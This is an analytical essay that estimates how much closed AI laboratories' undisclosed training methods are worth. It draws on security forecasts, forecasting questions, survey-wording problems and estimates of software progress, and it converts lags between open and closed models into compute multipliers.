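*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, says a laboratory meets a given security level for its secrets if it can reliably stop an attacker of matching strength from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes of information from the past month, or roughly 170 words of English text out of 1,700. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to such information, and that an attacker might be able to steal some of it by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

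Those numbers describe how easily secrets could leak. Dean's closest estimate of what the secrets are worth is a lag of about six months between Chinese companies and the best internal American models, but part of that lag comes from the Chinese companies having fewer chips. The published polls of security professionals behind the forecast cover theft, spies and the difficulty of defence. In the scenario, China closes much of the gap by stealing a model's weights in early 2027, so that part is still untested. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) later delayed the group's median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, mostly because of changes to the group's model rather than new evidence.

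| Source | What the figure measures | Figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck and Anders | Foresight as useful as one company's private information | 2.5 months | For a well-connected safety researcher |
| Situational Awareness | Compute advantage from secret methods | 10× to 100× | Within a few years, if the secrets don't leak |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Yearly efficiency gain across the field | About 3× | Public and secret methods together, 2012–2023 |
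| Dean | China's lag behind internal American models | About 6 months | All causes together, until early 2027 |

Only Aschenbrenner directly estimates how much compute secret techniques are worth, and his figure is a conditional forecast rather than a measurement.

### What insiders cannot or will not say

Insiders may know how much compute a method saves and still be badly wrong about whether other developers already have it. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI incorrectly assumed other companies knew about its use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. People at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, so an employee at either company could have made the opposite mistake of thinking that only their company knew them.

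Few employees know a whole recipe. Buck and Anders think a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive, but the remainder may still be large. Stricter security would leave employees knowing less, so fewer people could estimate the combined value of a laboratory's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures that include dividing research into compartments with separate confidentiality agreements and, at higher security levels, planting false information to trace leaks. Dean expected the number of people with broad access at the leading company to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to around 100 by the end of 2027.

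Confidentiality also affects who answers and what they say. Shlegeris's contacts in AI safety usually share only what their employers would approve of. An anonymous survey could ask each person for a single multiplier and a range, without asking about the methods. People who recently moved from a closed laboratory to an open developer would be especially useful because they have seen how both train models, though their confidentiality agreements might prevent them from giving even a multiplier.

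Commercial motives could bias the answers in either direction. Employees who own shares benefit if investors believe their company's methods are hard to copy. A company that wants tighter export controls has a reason to stress chips instead, and so does an open developer raising money to buy them. Outside experts have interests too. Aschenbrenner was arguing for a huge security effort, which is easier to justify if secrets are worth a hundredfold increase in compute. Shlegeris works outside the companies, and a low estimate makes it seem that he misses less by doing so. A survey should report answers separately for each group, because a single median would depend on how many people from each group took part.

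### What forecasting panels have asked

Forecasting panels avoid some of these problems by asking people to predict public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and forecasters with strong track records. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. But none of the headline results from the first four surveys concerns the gap between open and closed models or the value of undisclosed techniques.

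Other forecasting sites have asked more closely related questions. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how much later a Chinese developer would train a model with the same amount of compute. The median answer was 11.6 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. Only 14 people took part, and the question measures access to compute rather than knowledge.

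Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* is a prediction market on how far behind open models will be in 2027. It uses play money and has attracted very little of it. Its expected delay is 9.3 months, but it gives only a 50% chance of a delay longer than six months. The average is higher than the median because the market gives a small chance to very long delays, including 6% to more than two years. It also gives an 18% chance of no delay.

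Some forecasting questions never get a usable answer. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked the same question about each of several years and drew 126 forecasters. Metaculus resolved it as "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, but annulled it for 2026. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will lead a major leaderboard on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. A "yes" could mean that open developers caught up or that closed laboratories stopped releasing their best models.

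### How wording changes the answer

Readers can easily misunderstand what a survey measured, as a dispute over one LEAP question shows. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, but originally reported that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match.

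titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that these are different questions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The table adapts titotal's example to show how that one belief can lead to several answers.

| Question | Expert's assumption about the panel | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" as a group? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
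| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 86% of them if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 35% or 20% |

The second answer is $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2$, or 36%. The last answer depends on the scoring rule. An expert should give the weighted average, 35%, to minimise the average squared error, or the median outcome, 20%, to minimise the average absolute error.

The institute corrected its report to give the 23% as a predicted share of panellists, but this didn't settle what the respondents had meant. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one experienced forecaster admitted to misreading it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario included impressive advances, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. Offering that as the lowest option may have pushed people towards faster forecasts.

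The institute's wording makes sense because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panellists' votes. titotal recommends asking experts for their own belief as well as a prediction that can be scored. The same approach would suit the knowledge gap. A prediction of what most experts will say about the gap in 2028 can be checked, but someone could predict a large number either because they believe the gap is large or because they expect other experts to exaggerate it.

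A misleading baseline can also distort the answers. The Manifold question comes from a questionnaire by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, whose *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) explains that vague predictions can't be refuted. The question's background text gives a delay of two years between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but the delay was only 16 months under the question's own rule, which counts from public release. The two-year figure is roughly right if the count starts when OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, about seven months before its release.

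### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have often done well when they could extend a public trend. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
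| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but forecast revenue was only about half the actual figure. Part of the revenue error may come from the survey's baseline, which used an OpenAI figure that was already months out of date. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, so other groups' accuracy may differ.

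LEAP's experts were less accurate in forecasting a coding benchmark. In late 2025 their median forecast for scores on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure almost immediately. Its score is a noisy measure because the model solved five of only 15 problems.

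People also tend to be overconfident when they forecast numbers. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions and found that only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast, when good calibration would have put about eight there. Both of those questions were about the number of papers published on a topic, which is relatively easy to extrapolate.

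Extrapolation can fail for the open-closed gap too. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one index to the day it would reach zero. When that day came, Raschka's calculation on another index from the same company put the lag at 93 days. The value of undisclosed techniques should be even harder to forecast, because there is no public series of past values to extrapolate or check answers against.

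### Two questions that could be resolved

A question about the lag can use public data:

> For each day from 1 October to 31 December 2027, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and find the last date on which no released closed model scored higher. How many months, on average, will have passed since that date?

This wording uses the models' best-estimate scores, the rule that gave six months instead of four in Epoch AI's May calculation. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* noticed that the gap disappears as both kinds of model near 100%. The ECI avoids this problem because it has no maximum score, but the question still needs conditions to close other loopholes.

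| Loophole | Condition |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI changes or discontinues the index | Use the scores published on 15 January 2028, or a named substitute if there are none |
| Thieves publish a closed model's weights | Count only weights that the developer chose to release |
| A leading closed laboratory releases the weights of an older model | Exclude developers that held the top closed score in the previous two years |
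| A model leads because it has taken only a few tests | Require results on at least eight benchmarks |
| An open model takes the overall lead | Record the lag as zero |
| Closed laboratories keep their best models private | No full remedy, so report how long ago the last closed leader came out |

Even with these conditions, the question measures the combined effect of knowledge, compute, data and teacher models. Isolating knowledge requires an experiment:

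> An independent auditor arranges for a closed laboratory to train a model with $10^{23}$ FLOP, using the methods behind its best public model as of 1 January 2028. Engineers from a leading open developer, who have not seen those methods, train models with the same raw data and teacher models. How many times the laboratory's compute will they need to match that model's score?

The open team would train six models, with a quarter, a half, one, two, four and eight times the laboratory's compute. The two smallest runs are needed because the open developer may be more efficient than the laboratory. If none of the six matches the laboratory's model, the answer is "more than 8×". All seven models together would take 16.75 times the compute of the laboratory's run. At Olmo 3's cost of 2.75 million dollars for about $10^{24}$ FLOP, they would cost roughly 4.6 million dollars, plus the cost of preparatory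 experiments.

Both teams could game this design. The laboratory might hold back its best methods, so the auditor would need to compare the laboratory's code with the code that trained the public model. Either team might train on the test questions, so the auditor should write new ones after training ends. The open team should receive raw data rather than the laboratory's filtered version, because knowing what to filter out is part of what the experiment measures. Repeating the experiment at $10^{22}$ FLOP would add only about a tenth to the cost and would show whether the advantage grows with scale.

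Laboratories could refuse to take part however the question was worded. If none took part by an agreed deadline, the question would be void, and forecasters would have little reason to spend time on it. Laboratories with the most valuable methods would have the most reason to refuse, so a forecast of the result would apply only to laboratories willing to be tested.

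## Putting the estimates on one scale

Delays in months, gaps in benchmark points and efficiency ratios all provide evidence about the multiplier $m$. An open developer would need $m$ times a closed laboratory's compute to make up for what it does not know. Months are the hardest to convert, because the result depends on how fast methods improve and how much compute each side used. If the closed side used ten times as much compute, a four-month lag implies an $m$ of about 0.4 on current figures, which favours open developers. A nine-month lag implies an $m$ of about 1.9, which favours closed laboratories.

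### From months to multipliers

Let $r$ be the yearly rate of software progress. If $r$ is 3, a fixed level of performance takes a third as much compute each year. A developer whose methods are $L$ months out of date then needs more compute than an up-to-date one by a factor of

$$m = r^{L/12}$$

| Software progress per year | 4 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.3× |
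| 10× | 2.2× | 5.6× |
| 60× | 3.9× | 22× |

A benchmark lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the score an open model has now. It equals the lag in methods only if the open model used as much compute as that closed model. If the open model used less, its methods must be better than the closed model's, and using the benchmark lag as the measure overstates the knowledge gap.

A long lag can also have little to do with methods. Meta's OPT-175B came 23 months after GPT-3, and at 3× a year that lag converts to 8×, even though OpenAI had already published most of GPT-3's recipe.

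### Estimates of software progress

The 3× rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that methods improve at a steady exponential rate, so that a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more training text than it has. They looked for the rate that best explained how well each model predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is $2^{12/8.4}$, or 2.7× a year. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to 64× to 1.5× a year. The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models.

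The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues that introduced the method behind the ECI used capability scores instead of text prediction. It relates a model's capability $\theta$ to its training compute $C$ by

$$\theta = k \ln C + b$$

where $k$ is the gain from extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With a $k$ of 0.168 and a $\Delta b$ of 0.297, that is about 6×. The researchers could estimate $k$ only from three families of Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less and the formula therefore credits more of the field's progress to methods.

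Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time. They estimated a rate of 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5× gain from shared progress between two periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, which is also roughly 3.5× a year.

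In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed these studies and made a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Ho's guess is higher than most of the published figures because none of them fully captures improvements in post-training. But Ho also points out that 10× looks strange over a longer period, because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of that millionfold gain, though not necessarily all of it.

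### Progress at the frontier and the cost of catching up

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, the rate at which the least compute needed to reach an existing capability level has fallen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk, published such estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels, the paper draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The weighted average of the slopes is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×.

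Each line depends on only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that this implies compute efficiency improving by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, per year. A more natural explanation is that xAI used its compute inefficiently.

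Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, even when both are measured accurately. A follower knows that the result is possible, can tune its model for benchmarks that already exist, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. A rate of 60× therefore includes help from teacher models, although the definition of the knowledge gap holds that help equal.

The catch-up rate still helps estimate how much a follower gains by waiting. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 17 weeks after GPT-5, and at 60× a year, the compute needed to match GPT-5 would have fallen 3.8× in that time. DeepSeek's apparent efficiency lead was about sixfold, so waiting could explain most of it at this rate, but less than half at 10× a year.

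| Source | What became cheaper | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a given accuracy in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.5–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training to a given MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | About 3.5× | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training to a given length of task | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a given capability, among the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
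| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same, among the most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Anson Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Reaching a level that another model has already reached | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The last range is MIRI's 80% interval for the coming year, around a central forecast of 20×.

Combined estimates depend on which figures they include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites 3–60×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The main estimate, 3.2× a year, measures the falling cost of running models rather than training them. Another, only 1.1× a year, counts only gains that do not grow with scale,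 and it pulls the pooled figure down.

### Objections to the rates

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill argues that laboratories' methods differ in quality, and that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. This objection applies to nearly every rate estimated from existing models. Ho and colleagues (2024), for example, treat the quality of methods as depending only on the date, as if Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good methods in the same year.

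If a laboratory with poor methods matches an efficient rival's score by buying extra compute, a regression will underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate how much of the field's progress came from software. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, the regression will underestimate software's contribution. In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate of software progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

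The published rate may be too high. Experiments that vary the amount of training data while keeping the methods fixed find an exponent of about 0.37 for the benefit of more data, whereas the 2024 study estimated 0.04. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, the growth rate could be about nine times too high, and correcting this would reduce 3× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in other ways, including the size of their models.

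The objection matters especially for measuring the knowledge gap, because the gap is the difference in methods between laboratories in the same year, and a model that lets methods vary only with time assumes there is no such difference. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random, but nobody has run one at frontier scale.

Others doubt that the methods have improved so quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at probably under 10×, or about 30% a year. It suggests that Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years, may involve double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed instead of 60%. If engineers restore it to 60%, they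 might call this a 1.5× software gain. But an outsider who counts the operations performed has already included that gain in the growth of compute, so multiplying the two rates would count it twice.

Software progress may not have a single rate, because new methods have helped the largest training runs most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore concludes that the usual calculation, which attributes to software whatever progress compute growth does not explain, is misspecified.

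### Correcting for compute

A better conversion of a benchmark lag accounts for the two sides' different amounts of compute. Let $g$ be the yearly growth in the training compute of frontier models. (This $g$ covers physical compute only, unlike the growth factor in the formula for a follower's delay.) Closed laboratories' effective compute then grows by $r \times g$ a year. If an open model matches the closed frontier of $L$ months ago, today's closed frontier has $(rg)^{L/12}$ times its effective compute. Part of that advantage is simply the ratio $R$ of closed to open training compute, and dividing by $R$ leaves the part that comes from knowledge:

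$$m = \frac{(r \times g)^{L/12}}{R}$$

For example, if $r$ is 10, $g$ is 4 and $R$ is 10, a four-month lag gives $40^{1/3}/10$, or about 0.3, and a nine-month lag gives $40^{3/4}/10$, or about 1.6. The same developers can therefore look ahead or behind in knowledge depending on which benchmarks measure the lag.

The value of $g$ is the easiest to update. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last revised in November 2026, puts growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year since 2020. Using this figure raises the two results to 0.37 and 1.9.

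The tenfold compute ratio is harder to improve. It comes from Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, so it is a ratio of company budgets, but the formula needs the ratio of training compute between two particular models. For the pairs of closed and open models compared at equal compute, estimates of that ratio range from 9 to 115, and all of them rely on uncertain figures for the closed model.

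The table below starts from a six-month lag, an $r$ of 10, a $g$ of 5 and an $R$ of 10, which give an $m$ of 0.71. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Values tried | Resulting $m$ | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio $R$ | 9 to 115 | 0.79 to 0.06 | 13 |
| Lag $L$ | 3 to 10 months | 0.27 to 2.6 | 10 |
| Software progress $r$ | 2× to 50× | 0.32 to 1.6 | 5 |
| Compute growth $g$ | 4× to 5× | 0.63 to 0.71 | 1.1 |

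The compute ratio matters most, closely followed by the lag. Software progress has less effect because the formula uses only a few months of it, though its effect grows with the lag. At ten months, raising $r$ from 2× to 50× increases $m$ almost fifteenfold.

An error in $g$ would matter even less than the table suggests. Researchers such as Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much effective compute a rise in capability required, then attribute to software whatever physical compute doesn't explain. If physical compute grew more slowly than they thought, software must have improved faster, and $r \times g$ stays the same.

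The ECI also provides a direct estimate of that product. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the rate in the Llama 3.1 models, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{14/9}$, or 36, each year. With compute growing 5× a year, software progress would be about 7×, close to Ho's guess. A good reason to prefer 9 points is that at 4 points per tenfold increase, the rate in the Gemma 2 models, software progress would have to be over 600× a year, ten times MIRI's highest figure.

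Setting $m$ to 1 gives the delay that a shortage of compute alone would cause. The formula is the same as before, except that the yearly growth is now $r \times g$. If that growth is 50× a year instead of the tenfold assumed earlier, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about seven months behind rather than twelve. If the open developer's lag is shorter than this delay, something else is helping it.

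The faster growth also weakens the explanation in the unconfirmed DeepSeek minutes. A twentyfold compute disadvantage would account for only about nine of the 12 to 18 months, and the rest would correspond to an $m$ of 2.5 to 18. The explanation does hold up if effective compute grows about 10× a year, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates.

### The main estimates compared

The next table converts benchmark lags with an $r$ of 10, a $g$ of 5 and an $R$ of 10. Ranges in brackets show the effect of varying $r$ from 2 to 50, except for the regression, where they show its 95% interval. The R1 and Shlegeris estimates concern knowledge rather than scores, so they use the plain conversion, $r^{L/12}$. The comparison of countries uses Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

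| Estimate | Original unit | Value of $m$ | What it leaves out | The true gap is probably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months | 0.27 (0.18–0.40) | Teacher models, unreleased closed models | Larger |
| Epoch AI, ahead in 5% of samples | 4 months | 0.37 (0.22–0.63) | The same, and tuning for public benchmarks | Larger |
| Epoch AI, higher best estimate | 6 months | 0.71 (0.32–1.6) | The same | Larger |
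| Epoch AI, average difference in 2026 | 8 ECI points | 0.77 | The same | Larger |
| Chinese against American models | 7 months | 0.98 (0.38–2.5) | The same, and the difference between open and closed | Larger |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 1.4–2.6 (0.46–10) | Teacher models, faulty hosting of open models | Unclear |
| OpenAI against DeepSeek, from Mertens and colleagues | Regression multiplier | 4.6 (0.07–300) | Most reasoning models, reliable compute figures | Unclear |
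| GPT-5 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | ECI points and compute | 0.16–0.4 | Teacher models, DeepSeek's later release | Larger |
| gpt-oss-120b against Qwen3-235B | ECI points at equal compute | 0.28 | Methods OpenAI kept out of an open model | Larger |
| Rebuilding R1's reinforcement learning | Under 2 months | Under 1.5 (1.1–1.9) | Other training stages, closed laboratories | Larger |
| Shlegeris's crystal ball | 2.5 months of foresight | 1.6 (1.2–2.3) | Engineering skill, benefit to model performance | Unclear |
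| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Compute advantage | 10–100 | Leaks and independent discovery | Smaller |
| Removing components of open recipes | Multiplier for each component | None | Components that outsiders do not know | – |
| Transparency checklists | Points | None | Whether others know the method, and its value | – |

Most rows based on public benchmarks fall below 1, while those based on private benchmarks are above 1. Both sets use the same conversion, so the difference comes entirely from the measured lag. If open developers' tuning for public tests causes much of that difference, the private figures are closer to the truth. But the private comparison also measures how long old gaps lasted, which can exceed the lag of the newest open model.

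Correcting for teacher models could raise most of the low results above 1. If training on closed models' outputs helped an open developer as much as tripling its compute, the six-month figure would rise from 0.71 to 2.1. Accounting for unreleased models would raise it further. If closed laboratories' best internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, and open developers held nothing back, the real lag would be nine months and $m$ would be 1.9 even before correcting for teachers. This assumes that the tenfold compute ratio also applies to the internal models. A larger ratio would lower $m$.

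Averaging the column would be a mistake. Several rows use the same ECI scores, and all the converted benchmark lags assume the same compute ratio, so an error in either would shift every row that relies on it. The rows also use different baselines. The R1 rebuild measures what DeepSeek knew beyond its own published report, whereas the comparison with GPT-5 measures OpenAI against DeepSeek.

### Why checklist scores have no conversion

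A gap in months can be converted to a compute multiplier because software progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability over time. A gap in ECI points can be converted too, because comparing models of different sizes shows how much capability increases with compute. No similar relationship connects what a company discloses to how well its models perform.

Transparency scores show no clear relationship with the multipliers from Mertens and colleagues. Meta and DeepSeek each satisfy 10 of the 30 training indicators, yet Meta's estimated multiplier is two to three times DeepSeek's. Google satisfies five, and its multiplier is similar to Meta's. The multipliers are imprecise and come from older models than the transparency scores do, so this comparison could miss a weak relationship.

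Better data would not solve the problem, because the knowledge gap can change without any change in disclosure. If DeepSeek privately discovered a method that OpenAI had kept secret, the gap would shrink, but neither company's score would change.
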